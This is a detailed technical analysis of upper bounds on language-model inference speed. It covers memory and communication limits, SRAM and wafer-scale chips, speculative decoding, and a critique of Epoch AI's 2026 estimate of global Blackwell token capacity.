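Erdil and the NVIDIA team made different assumptions about precision, chips and communication. Changing Erdil's assumptions to LIMINAL's one at a time shows how much each contributes to the gap for Llama 3 70B. The first four rows each use the best number of chips for Erdil's formula.

| Assumptions | Highest speed (tokens/s) |
|---|---|
| Erdil's: 16-bit weights, 3.3 TB/s per chip, four all-reduces per layer, delay growing with √n | 234 |
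| 8-bit weights | 307 |
| and 4 TB/s per chip | 332 |
| and three synchronisations per layer | 394 |
| and 1.5 microseconds per synchronisation, on 128 chips | 2,010 |

The difference in delay accounts for a factor of five, and all the other differences together for 1.7. The order in which the changes are made hardly matters. If each of the four all-reduces per layer takes a constant 1.5 microseconds, the limit for Erdil's 16-bit model on 128 H100s rises from 234 to 1,230, also a factor of about five. Under his formula, an all-reduce among 128 chips takes 20.6 microseconds, 14 times as long as in LIMINAL.

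For a group of eight chips, Erdil's formula gives 3.7 microseconds, which lies between the times Taneja and colleagues measured for vLLM's code and for their own faster version. LIMINAL's figure of 0.2 microseconds is a twelfth of the faster version's 2.4. For large groups, LIMINAL's time could instead be the longer of the two. If the faster version still took 2.4 microseconds with 128 chips, LIMINAL's equation would give Llama 3 70B 1,400 tokens per second, but nobody has tested that version on a group of that size.

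Erdil's figure is therefore a better estimate of what a provider could do with ordinary GPU software, but LIMINAL's is the safer upper bound, because a delay of 20 microseconds is clearly avoidable.

LIMINAL assumes that halving the bytes per weight halves the reading time. This gives a correct bound for 4-bit weights, but most of the software tested in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) fell far short of it. The paper reports decode times for one sequence on NVIDIA's L4, a small data-centre card. At 16 bits, decode ran close to the memory limit, at 62.3 milliseconds per token, so 4-bit weights should have cut the time to about 15.6. Two common 4-bit formats took 59.4 and 45.2 milliseconds, and a third, with code written for the chip's generation, took 17.4.

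### Checking LIMINAL

In the first version of the paper, the team checks LIMINAL against hardware with a single operation, multiplying a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix by a vector on an H100. LIMINAL predicted 146 microseconds, but the chip took 736. The team attributes the gap to the time needed to launch a program on the chip and to poor prefetching, with only half of the memory requests finding their data already in the on-chip cache.

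They then compared whole models with a detailed simulator of an unnamed commercial chip, at 4 bits and with 100,000-token texts.

| Model | LIMINAL (tokens/s) | Simulator (tokens/s) | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,053 | 463 | 44% |
| Llama 3 405B | 495 | 283 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 537 | 342 | 64% |

LIMINAL was too optimistic in all four tests, as an upper bound should be. However, the tests compared it with a simulator NVIDIA chose, not with measurements, and the DeepSeek row uses the formula that overcounted the weights. The revised *Efficient LLM Inference*, which covers six models instead of three, reports a mean absolute error of 7.6%. This is much better for forecasting, but a mean error doesn't show whether the bound held in every case.

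### SRAM machines in service

Groq used SRAM on a large scale before the LPX existed. *SHIP* (Bitar, Vayalapra and colleagues) describes Groq's public cloud, which generated hundreds of billions of tokens a day on first-generation chips. (The paper's team has since moved to NVIDIA.) Each chip has only 0.23 GB of SRAM, so Llama 3 70B at 8 bits needs more than 300 of them for the weights alone. Groq connects up to thousands of chips, divides them into groups, and gives each group some of the model's layers.

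Within a group of 72 chips, any chip can reach any other in at most three hops of 300 nanoseconds, or 0.9 microseconds. A group of 136 takes up to five hops, or 1.5 microseconds, the same figure as in LIMINAL. If a synchronisation needs only one crossing, 72-chip groups would raise the ceiling for Llama 3 70B from 2,778 to about 4,600 tokens per second.

Groq's compiler also plans every message in advance so that chips can calculate while data is travelling. NVIDIA makes the same claim for the LPX. LIMINAL adds the full communication delay to each step, so a machine that calculates during part of that delay could exceed LIMINAL's limit without breaking a physical one.

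Measured speeds are much lower. The 2024 comparison with GPU providers that Erdil used suggests Groq ran Llama 3 70B at 300 to 450 tokens per second, between a ninth and a sixth of LIMINAL's limit for SRAM. Groq's chips were older and smaller than the team's hypothetical one, so part of the gap comes from the hardware.

More recent data from OpenRouter, which routes requests to many providers, covers September and October 2025. Bitar and colleagues use it to compare Groq with the next two fastest providers for each of several models, and Groq had the lowest average time per request. Cerebras, which sells wafer-scale chips, was among the runners-up for two of the models. Time per request can't be converted into tokens per second because it also depends on queueing, prompt processing and answer length. Groq's engineers also chose which models to compare.

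Groq and the NVIDIA team disagreed about efficiency. Bitar and colleagues argue that GPUs waste most of their arithmetic capacity in decode, while SRAM chips can use theirs with much smaller batches. The formula for the critical batch size gives about 4 sequences for the LPX, if NVIDIA's arithmetic rate refers to 8-bit numbers, and 295 for the H100.

According to LIMINAL, SRAM and wafer-scale systems do well only when users want very high speeds. For Llama 3 70B with short texts, the wafer-scale design is 1.6 times as fast as HBM3e and produces at least ten times as many tokens per watt at that speed. At low speeds, both designs are nearly ten times less efficient than the DRAM chips. The power calculation leaves out the energy used for communication between chips, which favours designs that need hundreds of chips, so the real disadvantage at low speeds may be larger.

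Long texts are the hardest case for SRAM because it has too little capacity for their caches. The paper is inconsistent about how severe this limit is. It describes SRAM-only and wafer-scale designs as unable to serve even small models with 128,000-token texts, but shortly afterwards gives speeds of 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second for these designs and 3D-stacked DRAM at the same length.

NVIDIA avoids the problem by pairing the LPX with its Rubin GPUs. The SRAM chips do the feed-forward part of each layer, including the experts, and the GPUs handle prefill and the attention part of decode, so the KV cache can stay in HBM. But data must cross between the two kinds of chip in every layer, and any transfer time the machine can't overlap with other work would count as exposed delay in LIMINAL.

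## Speculative decoding: generating tokens faster than the memory limit seems to allow

The limit of 48 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B on one H100 assumes that the chip reads every weight once for each token. *LLM inference speed of light* makes the same assumption and, in a footnote, excludes programs that guess several tokens ahead and check them together. Such programs can exceed the limit without reading memory any faster. Two teams independently developed this method, called speculative decoding: Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) at Google, in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind, in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*.

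### Guessing and checking

A language model can't choose the fifth token before it knows the fourth. But if something else supplies a guess for the next few tokens, the model can process them all in one pass, as it does with a prompt. In speculative decoding the guesses usually come from a draft model, a second and much smaller language model. One round goes like this:

1. The draft model generates k tokens, one at a time.
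2. The large model processes them in a single pass, which gives its own probabilities for the next token at each of k + 1 positions.
3. The program goes through the draft from left to right and keeps or rejects each token. At the first rejection it draws a replacement and throws away the rest of the draft.
4. If it keeps all k tokens, it draws one more from the large model's last set of probabilities.

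A round therefore produces between 1 and k + 1 tokens. Chen and colleagues give three reasons why the large model's pass takes about as long as an ordinary single-token pass when k is small. The chip reads the weights once either way. It also reads the KV cache once, so speculation spreads the time spent on cache reads over several tokens, which batching does not do. And when the model is split across chips, the messages are so small that latency determines how long an all-reduce takes.

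The rule in step 3 keeps the large model's output distribution unchanged. Let p(x) be the large model's probability for token x and q(x) the draft model's. The program keeps a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x) / q(x)). If it rejects x, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is larger than q, with probability proportional to p − q.

Suppose that the large model gives "cat" 50%, "dog" 30% and "fox" 20%, and the draft model gives them 70%, 20% and 10%. The program keeps every "dog" and "fox" that the draft model proposes, but only five in seven of the "cats", which gives 50% "cat", 20% "dog" and 10% "fox". In the remaining 20% of cases it draws a replacement, which is "dog" or "fox" with equal probability, and the totals come to 50%, 30% and 20%. This procedure reproduces the large model's probabilities with any draft model, so a bad draft model slows generation without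 making the text worse. The acceptance probability is the sum, over all tokens, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities, which is 80% here.

The guarantee holds up to rounding errors. Chen and colleagues' model solved 47.0% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with speculative decoding and 45.1% without it, and they treat these scores as equivalent. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Speculative Decoding* that changing the batch size changes the length of answers even without speculation, which they attribute to the order in which the chip adds and rounds numbers.

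### Tokens per pass

Suppose that each draft token passes with probability a, whatever happened to the others. The round always yields one token, yields a second with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass is

1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, each pass yields 3.36 tokens on average. The H100 can still make only 48 passes per second, but it now generates up to 162 tokens per second.

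The 3.36-fold speed-up leaves out the draft model's own time. If one draft pass takes a fraction c of the time of a large-model pass, the speed-up falls to 3.36 / (1 + 4c). Leviathan and colleagues measured c below 0.05 for drafts about a hundredth the size of the large model, which leaves at least 135 tokens per second. On four H100s, Liu and colleagues estimated c at about 0.125 for a version of Llama with 1 billion weights drafting for Llama 3 70B, although the draft adds only 1.8% to the weights. At that value, the speed would be 108 tokens per second.

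Fixed overhead makes small models slow for their size. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, timed a model with 1.7 billion weights at 2.15 milliseconds per token on an NVIDIA B300. They attribute more than a millisecond of that to software and to launching programs on the chip.

Longer drafts soon stop increasing speed. The expected number of tokens can't exceed 1 / (1 − a), which is 5 for a = 0.8, while each extra draft token adds drafting time. Chen and colleagues got the best speed on news article summaries with three draft tokens.

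### Measured speeds

Leviathan and colleagues tested the formula on T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion weights, running on one TPU v4 with a batch size of 1. The table gives their results for translating English into German, with seven draft tokens per round and the most probable token always chosen.

| Draft model (weights) | Acceptance a | Relative time c | Predicted speed-up | Measured speed-up |
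|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 0.75 | 0.02 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 250 million | 0.80 | 0.04 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 800 million | 0.82 | 0.11 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The largest draft model made the most accurate predictions but gave the smallest speed-up. In the first row, the measured speed-up is higher than the predicted one, so the formula gives an estimate, not an upper bound. Leviathan and colleagues attribute the differences between predicted and measured speed-ups to software and to the assumption that acceptances are independent.

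Chen and colleagues compared their speeds with a memory ceiling, which they calculate from the model's size divided by the total memory bandwidth. They call it a hard ceiling on auto-regressive sampling, the ordinary method, which generates one token per pass. Their large model was Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 16 TPU v4 chips. Each chip reads its memory at 1.2 TB/s, according to *TPU v4* (2023). If the weights were stored at 16 bits, the shortest possible time per token would be 140 GB / 19.2 TB/s, or 7.3 milliseconds.

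| Method and task | Time per token (ms) | Tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 14.1 | 71 |
| Memory ceiling for ordinary decoding | 7.3 | 137 |
| Speculative, news summaries, random sampling | 7.52 | 133 |
| Speculative, news summaries, most probable token | 7.00 | 143 |
| Speculative, programming | 5.73 | 175 |

Ordinary decoding reached only half the ceiling, but two of the three speculative runs passed it, the same two that Chen and colleagues report as passing it. They think code gave the larger gain partly because it contains many stock phrases that a small model can predict.

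The delay between chips affected the design of the draft model. An ordinary model with 7 billion weights ran fastest on 4 chips, at 5 milliseconds per token, and got slower on 16. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a draft model with 4 billion weights but only 8 layers, which needs few all-reduces and took 1.8 milliseconds per token on the same 16 chips that ran Chinchilla.

Later methods make drafting faster. EAGLE and its successor EAGLE-3 add one small layer that drafts from the large model's internal results. According to *SpecBlock* (2026), EAGLE-3 had an accepted length of 5.89 tokens per pass on an A100 with a batch size of 1, but spent 31% of its time drafting. The paper's own method drafts in two steps instead of seven. Its accepted length is shorter, at 4.41 tokens, but it is 8 to 13% faster overall.

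Diffusion drafters fill in a whole block of tokens in one pass, so drafting eight tokens takes about as long as drafting one, as *Bastion* explains. In *Teaching Diffusion to Speculate Left-to-Right* (2026), Llama 3 8B ran 2.59 times as fast with such a drafter as with ordinary decoding in vLLM, compared with 1.48 times for an EAGLE-3 drafter that the same team trained under the same conditions.

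### Why the gain shrinks in large batches

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, the large model processes five positions to produce 3.36 tokens, so each token takes 49% more arithmetic. For one user, the extra arithmetic adds no time. But each sequence in a batch uses five times as much arithmetic per pass, so the H100's critical batch size drops from 295 sequences to 59. The table shows the limits for Llama 3 70B, assuming short texts and a draft model that takes no time.

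| Sequences | Ordinary decoding (tokens/s) | Four draft tokens (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 162 |
| 59 | 2,840 | 9,560 |
| 198 | 9,540 | 9,570 |
| 295 | 14,200 | 9,570 |

When a batch has more than about 198 sequences, speculation with four draft tokens makes the server slower. A server can avoid this by drafting fewer tokens as the batch grows. Epoch AI, in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), assumes that speculation makes decoding three times as fast, but only while memory bandwidth is the limit.

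Liu and colleagues measured how the speedup declines with batch size in vLLM on H100s. On school mathematics problems, EAGLE made Llama 3.1 8B 1.73 times as fast at a batch size of 1 and 1.21 times as fast at 128. In a separate test with other server software, they compared drafts of three tokens with drafts of 21 tokens arranged as a tree of alternatives. The tree was slightly faster for one user. At a batch size of 64, it was slower than ordinary decoding on every task, while the short drafts still helped. These results fit the critical batch size of 295 well, since 64 sequences come to 1,408 positions per pass with the trees and 256 with the short drafts.

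Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpec*, found a crossover at a much smaller batch size. EAGLE-3 sped up a coding agent more than 2.5-fold at a batch size of 1 but slowed it down at batch sizes above 32. They blame the chip's ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth, which they put at 256 for the A100, and the high share of EAGLE-3's draft tokens that the large model rejected, 53%. With 32 sequences, a limit of 256 positions would still leave room for seven draft tokens each, so software overhead probably played a part too. The team also proposes a competing method, so they had a reason to look for cases where EAGLE-3 does badly.

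The gain doesn't always shrink as batches grow. In *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025), it fell with batch size for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion weights, but Llama 3.1 8B gained more in large batches than in small ones. Long texts also keep decode memory bound at any batch size. With speculative decoding, the seven users whose 8,192-token texts fill an H100 could get up to about 1,000 tokens per second in total instead of 297.

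However, the draft model also needs memory. When Liu and colleagues paired Qwen3-8B with a draft model of 0.6 billion weights, the cache grew from 144 to 256 KB per token, so only slightly more than half as many long conversations would fit in memory.

### Other ways past the ceiling

Unlike speculative decoding, lower precision changes the large model slightly. Llama 3 70B takes up half as many bytes at 4 bits per weight as at 8, which raises the limit for one user from 48 to 96 tokens per second. On NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a graphics card, the memory ceiling for ordinary decoding of the 16-bit version of Mistral 7B is 71 tokens per second. *LLM inference speed of light* reports 149 tokens per second for llama.cpp with about 4.5 bits per weight, although the program reached only 58% of the ceiling at that precision, compared with 82% at 16 bits.

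Rounding the weights shifts every probability the model calculates. Chen and colleagues describe 8-bit and even 4-bit storage as losing little or no quality, while Manohararajah and Thangarasa warn that too much compression makes answers worse. Rounding can also be combined with speculative decoding by using a heavily rounded copy of a model as the draft model for the original, with the acceptance rule correcting the copy's errors.

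Mixture-of-experts models run faster than a ceiling calculated from the size of the whole file, as gpt-oss-120b does on the Mac Studio, because the chip reads only some of their weights for each token. Speculative decoding helps these models less, because different draft tokens use different experts, so the chip reads more weights in each pass. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it reads about 3 billion weights for one token and, by the formula for expert use in a batch, about 6.8 billion for five, so the pass takes 2.3 times as long. With 3.36 tokens per pass, the speed-up is at most 1.5 times, unless neighbouring tokens tend to use the same experts.

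Diffusion language models don't have to generate tokens one at a time. According to *Ceiling-Clipped Acceptance Histograms Indicate Stranded Speed-up in Block-Diffusion Speculative Decoding* (2026), block-diffusion models generate text in blocks and fill in the tokens of each block in parallel. They usually need several passes to refine each block. If a model the size of Llama 3 70B took 8 passes to write 32 tokens, it would produce 4 tokens per pass and could reach about 190 tokens per second on an H100. It would also need eight times as much arithmetic per token, which would lower the limit for large batches from 14,200 to about 1,800 tokens per second. Because it would be a different model, trained differently, its speed would not set a limit for Llama, and its answers might not be as good.

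### What stays bounded

None of these methods makes the memory faster, so an H100 still can't make more than 48 full passes per second with Llama 3 70B at 8 bits. The number of tokens per pass depends on the algorithm and, with speculative decoding, on the text. Liu and colleagues found that drafting by copying from earlier text, which needs no draft model, sometimes produced more than 15 tokens in one pass when editing code, but did worse than EAGLE on most other tasks. With k draft tokens, the only limit that holds for every text is about 48 × (k + 1) tokens per second, or 241 for k = 4.

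A bound on tokens per second therefore has to name the algorithm it covers. Chen and colleagues named theirs, and their result doesn't contradict their own ceiling. Bounds on speculative decoding likewise have to name the drafting methods they cover. Liu and colleagues calculate a theoretical upper bound of 4.9 times the ordinary speed by assuming a perfect choice between EAGLE and copying at every position, so their bound applies only to combinations of these two methods. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who work for the company Exstill, report up to 6.6 times the ordinary speed for large open models with a small draft model on a separate chip. Their figure comes from simulating a chip that nobody has manufactured yet, but it doesn't contradict the lower bound of 4.9 times because it uses a different drafting method.

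Better drafts cannot raise the limit set by the chip's arithmetic speed, because the large model still has to process at least one position for every token in the answer. For Llama 3 70B on an H100, that limit is 14,200 tokens per second. A program could exceed it by skipping the large model's check for some tokens, but its text would no longer follow the large model's distribution.

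## The token output of the world's Blackwell chips: Epoch AI's 2026 estimate

Speculative decoding can't raise the limit set by a chip's arithmetic speed, so the combined arithmetic speed of many chips gives a rough limit on how much text they could generate with a given model. On 25 May 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of the total token output of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Epoch AI started with a roofline calculation for one rack, lowered the result to fit benchmarks, and multiplied by the number of racks sold.

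### One model on 48,000 racks

The calculation assumes that every rack runs Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 1 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Epoch AI rated it the most capable open model at the time. The weights take half a byte each and the KV cache one byte per number. A rack holds 72 chips with fast links between them, and it comes in two versions. (A PFLOP/s is a million billion operations per second.)

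| | GB200 rack | GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic (PFLOP/s) | 720 | 1,080 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 576 | 576 |
| Memory capacity (TB) | 13.4 | 20.7 |
| Racks sold by the end of 2025 | 27,000 | 21,000 |

The rack counts probably come from Epoch AI's database of chip sales. The database relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The two kinds of rack had only about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate leaves out Google's TPUs, AMD's chips and older NVIDIA hardware.

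In the standard case, each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000. These figures are close to the averages on OpenRouter, about 6,000 tokens in and 800 out. Two further cases with prompts of 25,000 and 128,000 tokens represent coding agents. Every user must get at least 35 tokens per second, counting the wait for prefill.

### Prefill and decode on one rack

Suppose that a GB200 rack serves a batch of B users. In prefill, each token needs 2 × 32 billion FLOP for the weights, so a prompt of 8,000 tokens needs 512 trillion, which takes the rack 0.71 milliseconds. For attention, Epoch AI counts

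2 × (key size + value size) × text length × heads × layers

The post doesn't give the numbers of heads and layers, but Kimi K2's configuration file lists 64 heads in each of 61 layers, with keys and values of 128 numbers. With these values, attention takes 128 trillion FLOP per prompt. It uses 8-bit numbers, which the rack processes at half the 4-bit rate, so it takes 0.36 milliseconds. The total of 1.07 milliseconds agrees with the published figure of 1 × B milliseconds.

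The formula compares each token with the whole prompt. A strict bound would leave out later tokens, which cuts the time to 0.89 milliseconds.

The rack also has to read 500 GB of weights, which takes 0.87 milliseconds regardless of the number of users, and write a 280 MB cache for each user, which takes almost no time. Prefill is therefore compute bound at any batch size.

In each decode pass, the rack reads the 500 GB of weights and the cache of every sequence in the batch. Each sequence grows from 8,000 to 9,000 tokens over 1,000 passes, so its cache holds 8,500 tokens on average. For a batch of B sequences, the 1,000 passes take 868 + 0.5B milliseconds of reading and 0.3B milliseconds of arithmetic, so decode is memory bound at any batch size.

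This part of Epoch AI's post contains two errors that don't affect the result. It gives the cache size as 280 MB for 8,000 tokens, then as 265 MiB (278 MB) for 8,500 tokens, when the second figure should be about 298 MB. The website version also gives the average text length as half the sum of input and output, or 4,500 tokens, while the newsletter version has the correct formula, input plus half of output. The calculation itself uses 8,500 tokens, and the cache term rounds to 0.5 with either cache size.

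The third slip does matter. Epoch AI first gives the decode arithmetic as 0.3B milliseconds "for each decoding step", but later uses 0.5B when it adds up the stages. In the configuration file, the weights take 0.09 milliseconds per user over all 1,000 steps and attention takes 0.19, so 0.3 is correct for the whole answer, not for each step. The 0.5 may come from the memory term, which has the same value.

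### How compressed attention saves memory traffic

Like DeepSeek's models, Kimi K2.6 does extra arithmetic in attention to shrink its KV cache. With ordinary attention, each of its 64 heads would store a 128-number key and a 128-number value in each of its 61 layers, or 1 MB per token at one byte per number. The model instead stores one compressed list per layer, shared by all the heads, of 512 numbers plus 64 that encode the token's position. That takes 35 KB per token, 28 times less.

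A head needs keys to compare its query with, and it could rebuild them by multiplying each stored list c by a matrix E. But in decode it would have to repeat this for every earlier token at every step. The rebuilding can be avoided because

q · (E c) = (Eᵀ q) · c

The head can transform its one query q and compare the result directly with the stored lists, and a similar rearrangement works for the values. Since E is fixed, the server can merge it into the model's other matrices when it loads them. Epoch AI calls this absorption.

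With compressed attention, each comparison involves 512 numbers instead of 128, which takes about four times the arithmetic. In a footnote, Epoch AI reduces this to about three times, because the position numbers can't be absorbed. For one user with 8,500 tokens of text, ordinary attention would take the rack 0.05 microseconds of arithmetic and 14.7 microseconds of reading from memory per step, while compressed attention takes 0.19 microseconds of arithmetic and 0.52 of reading. Compression raises the operational intensity of attention from 2 FLOP per byte to about 230, which is still below the rack's ridge point of 625 for 8-bit arithmetic.

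### Overlapping the two stages

During prefill, the memory is mostly idle, and during decode, the arithmetic units are. Chunked prefill uses both at once. The server cuts new users' prompts into pieces and adds a piece to each decode pass, so the arithmetic for the prompt runs while the memory is busy with weights and caches. If the overlap is perfect, the time to serve a batch is the larger of the total arithmetic time and the total memory time:

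t = max(1.0B + 0.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

This uses Epoch AI's 0.5B for decode arithmetic. The two sides are equal at 869 users. Above that, the rack is compute bound and produces 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or 667,000 per second. With the corrected 0.3B, the two sides are equal at about 1,090 users and the maximum rises to 769,000 tokens per second.

At 869 users, a batch would take 2.2 seconds if the stages ran one after the other, and takes 1.3 seconds when they overlap. Much larger batches gain little from overlapping, because reading weights then takes up a small part of the total time. The overlap also works only for the multiplications by weights, because each user's attention needs its own cache and has to run separately. Epoch AI includes this in its detailed calculation and finds that it matters mainly for long texts.

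The published throughput for one rack is 610,000 tokens per second in one place and 640,000 in another, while the printed formula gives 667,000. The 610,000 figure should be somewhat lower than the formula's result because it includes speculative decoding, which adds arithmetic to decode. The 640,000 figure is unexplained. Epoch AI's total of 36 billion tokens per second before calibration uses the 610,000 figure and counts each GB300 rack as 1.5 GB200 racks: 610,000 × (27,000 + 1.5 × 21,000) = 35.7 billion.

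### Calibration against InferenceX

At the crossover, each user would receive about 770 tokens per second from a model with a trillion weights, assuming no time is lost to exchanges between the 72 chips. For a more realistic estimate, Epoch AI used InferenceX, a benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes InferenceX, formerly called InferenceMAX, as open-source, reproducible and independent of chip vendors. According to *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), it runs continuous tests on hundreds of chips, so the results reflect changes in the software over time. Each entry records the chips, batch size, number formats, and prompt and answer lengths.

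Epoch AI took 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6, and fitted three numbers to the waiting time for the first token and the time per token after that:

- 65% of the peak arithmetic rate,
- 30% of the peak memory bandwidth,
- a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step.

The fit minimises the median error, so that a few badly configured tests don't distort it. Before fitting, the model overestimated speeds fivefold on average. As with other calibrated rooflines, better software could beat the predicted speeds.

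Epoch AI's 30% bandwidth efficiency is much lower than the 70 to 83% that Qiu and colleagues measured with copy tests. Epoch AI explains that the figure includes the time for moving data between chips, which its model otherwise ignores. The 5-millisecond delay is plausible because Erdil's simple formula for all-reduces gives 3.7 milliseconds for 72 chips and 61 layers.

Calibration lowers the estimated throughput of a GB200 rack from 610,000 tokens per second to 65% of that, or about 400,000. The other two calibration numbers hardly affect this result, because a rack with enough users is compute bound even if its memory delivers only 30% of its peak bandwidth.

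The figure extrapolates far beyond the tests, however. At 35 tokens per second each, 400,000 tokens per second means about 11,400 users on one rack. Epoch AI notes that the fastest tests of this model used systems much smaller than a full rack. SemiAnalysis now lists a GB200 NVL72 result for the Kimi K2 family with the same prompt and answer lengths, in which about 1,200 users got 64 tokens per second each. That is 77,000 output tokens per second, less than a fifth of 400,000. (The same entry gives 8,980 tokens per second per chip, which only makes sense if it includes the prompts. A ninth of it, for 72 chips, is 72,000.)

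More users would raise the total, since 64 tokens per second is well above the required 35. But the test suggests that 400,000 is still an optimistic forecast. If every rack produced 77,000, all 48,000 together would produce 3.7 billion.

### The totals

The published totals are 20 billion output tokens per second for prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for 25,000 and 500 million for 128,000. That is 150,000 to 7 million tokens a month for each person on Earth. A recalculation with the configuration file's numbers comes close to all three totals, using only the arithmetic time at 65% efficiency and counting a GB300 rack as 1.5 GB200 racks.

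| Prompt (tokens) | Arithmetic per request (ms) | One GB200 rack at full efficiency (tokens/s) | All racks at 65% (billion tokens/s) | Epoch AI's total (billion tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.34 | 744,000 | 28 | 20 |
| 25,000 | 6.35 | 158,000 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 128,000 | 105 | 9,500 | 0.36 | 0.5 |

The factor of 1.5 for the newer rack is probably too high. SemiAnalysis measured 2,537 tokens per second per chip on the B300, the chip in the GB300, at 34 tokens per second per user, and lists 2,078 for the older B200 at the same per-user speed. The B300 was only 1.2 times as fast, although it has 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic throughput. With a ratio of 1.2, the older and newer racks produce 400,000 and 490,000 tokens per second, and the total is about 21 billion, close to the published 20 billion.

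Prompt length affects the total output more than any other input. A prompt 16 times as long cuts the output by a factor of 40, because the number of token pairs in attention grows with the square of the length. At 128,000 tokens, the prompt's attention takes 91 of the 105 milliseconds per request. Counting only each token's pairs with earlier tokens would nearly halve the time per request and raise the total to about 640 million.

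Epoch AI describes long requests as "more deeply memory-bound", which contradicts its own formulas. It finds that the number of users at which a rack becomes compute bound falls from 869 to 130 when the prompt grows to 25,000 tokens, though the formulas give about 180 rather than 130.

The description would be right if the server had already processed most of the prompt. Epoch AI treats every request as new, but a coding agent resends the same growing text each turn, and a server can keep its KV cache between turns. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis added such a workload to InferenceX. It replays 393 recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code, as described in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and more than 95% of the input could come from the cache. The sessions come from SemiAnalysis's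 own staff, so other users may differ. Quilici and colleagues now call fixed-length tests an inaccurate measure of workloads, though still a useful baseline. NVIDIA describes another agent benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, with requests of 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and a mean of about 27,000, near the middle case of 25,000.

If 95% of a 128,000-token prompt is in the cache, the rack processes only 6,400 new tokens. The arithmetic per request falls from 105 milliseconds to 8, and reading the cache for 1,000 output tokens takes another 7.8. At the calibrated efficiencies, reading the cache would take 26 milliseconds and the arithmetic 12, so memory becomes the bottleneck unless speculative decoding spreads the reads over several tokens. Either way, the rack could serve several times as many requests as in the published estimate. The 500 million figure is therefore not an upper bound for agents that reuse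 their text.

The total also depends on which model the chips run. Epoch AI guesses from prices that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, so the same racks would produce fewer GPT-5.5 tokens. In July 2026, Kimi released K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and a different kind of attention, so K2.6 was soon outdated even as a stand-in for open models.

### Growth of the world's inference capacity

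Epoch AI expects token capacity for a fixed model and text length to grow 3.4-fold a year, whether requests are short or long. This is the rate at which the installed chips' total arithmetic capacity is growing. Their memory bandwidth is growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year, so arithmetic is the limit in the long run. A chart extends the projection to 2032.

This 3.4-fold annual growth is close to the rate of about 3.3-fold that *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) gives for all AI chips since 2022. Newer sales data suggest slower growth from now on. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, October 2026) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. The installed total can grow faster than sales for a while, but if sales keep growing 2.5-fold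 a year, the total's growth will slow to that rate as the early chips become a negligible part of it. Over six years, 3.4-fold annual growth multiplies capacity by about 1,500, and 2.5-fold growth by about 240.

Peak arithmetic may also be the wrong thing to track. Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that rates chips by memory and the links between chips as well as by arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published in November 2026, Li applied the index to chip sales and found that inference capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit arithmetic had grown only 2.6-fold.

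*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on this work, states that the index assumes 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones per request. This is nearly the opposite of the May estimate, which assumes fresh prompts. Capacity grew 4.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. Blackwell chips provide 73% of the capacity by this measure but 50% of the peak arithmetic capacity.

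Even so, Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a GB300 chip has eight times the capacity of an H200, but the next chip, the Rubin VR200, has only 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. The index doesn't take software into account, and the GB300 reached about half the calculated throughput in a check with Kimi K3.

### Supply compared with demand

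Google reported processing about 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products. The newsletter Exponential View estimated that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or 5 billion per second, which is about four times Google's figure. Epoch AI originally wrote "forty times" and corrected it after a reader pointed out the error.

Both demand figures very likely include input tokens, while the supply figures count only output. Epoch AI corrects for this in Google's figure, using a ratio of eight input tokens to one output token, which leaves 130 million output tokens per second. It does not correct the world total. The same ratio would reduce that total from 5 billion to about 560 million tokens per second, and a supply of 20 billion is 36 times as large. Epoch AI also found that token counts were growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers.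 If that growth continues and capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, a 36-fold surplus would last a little over three years.

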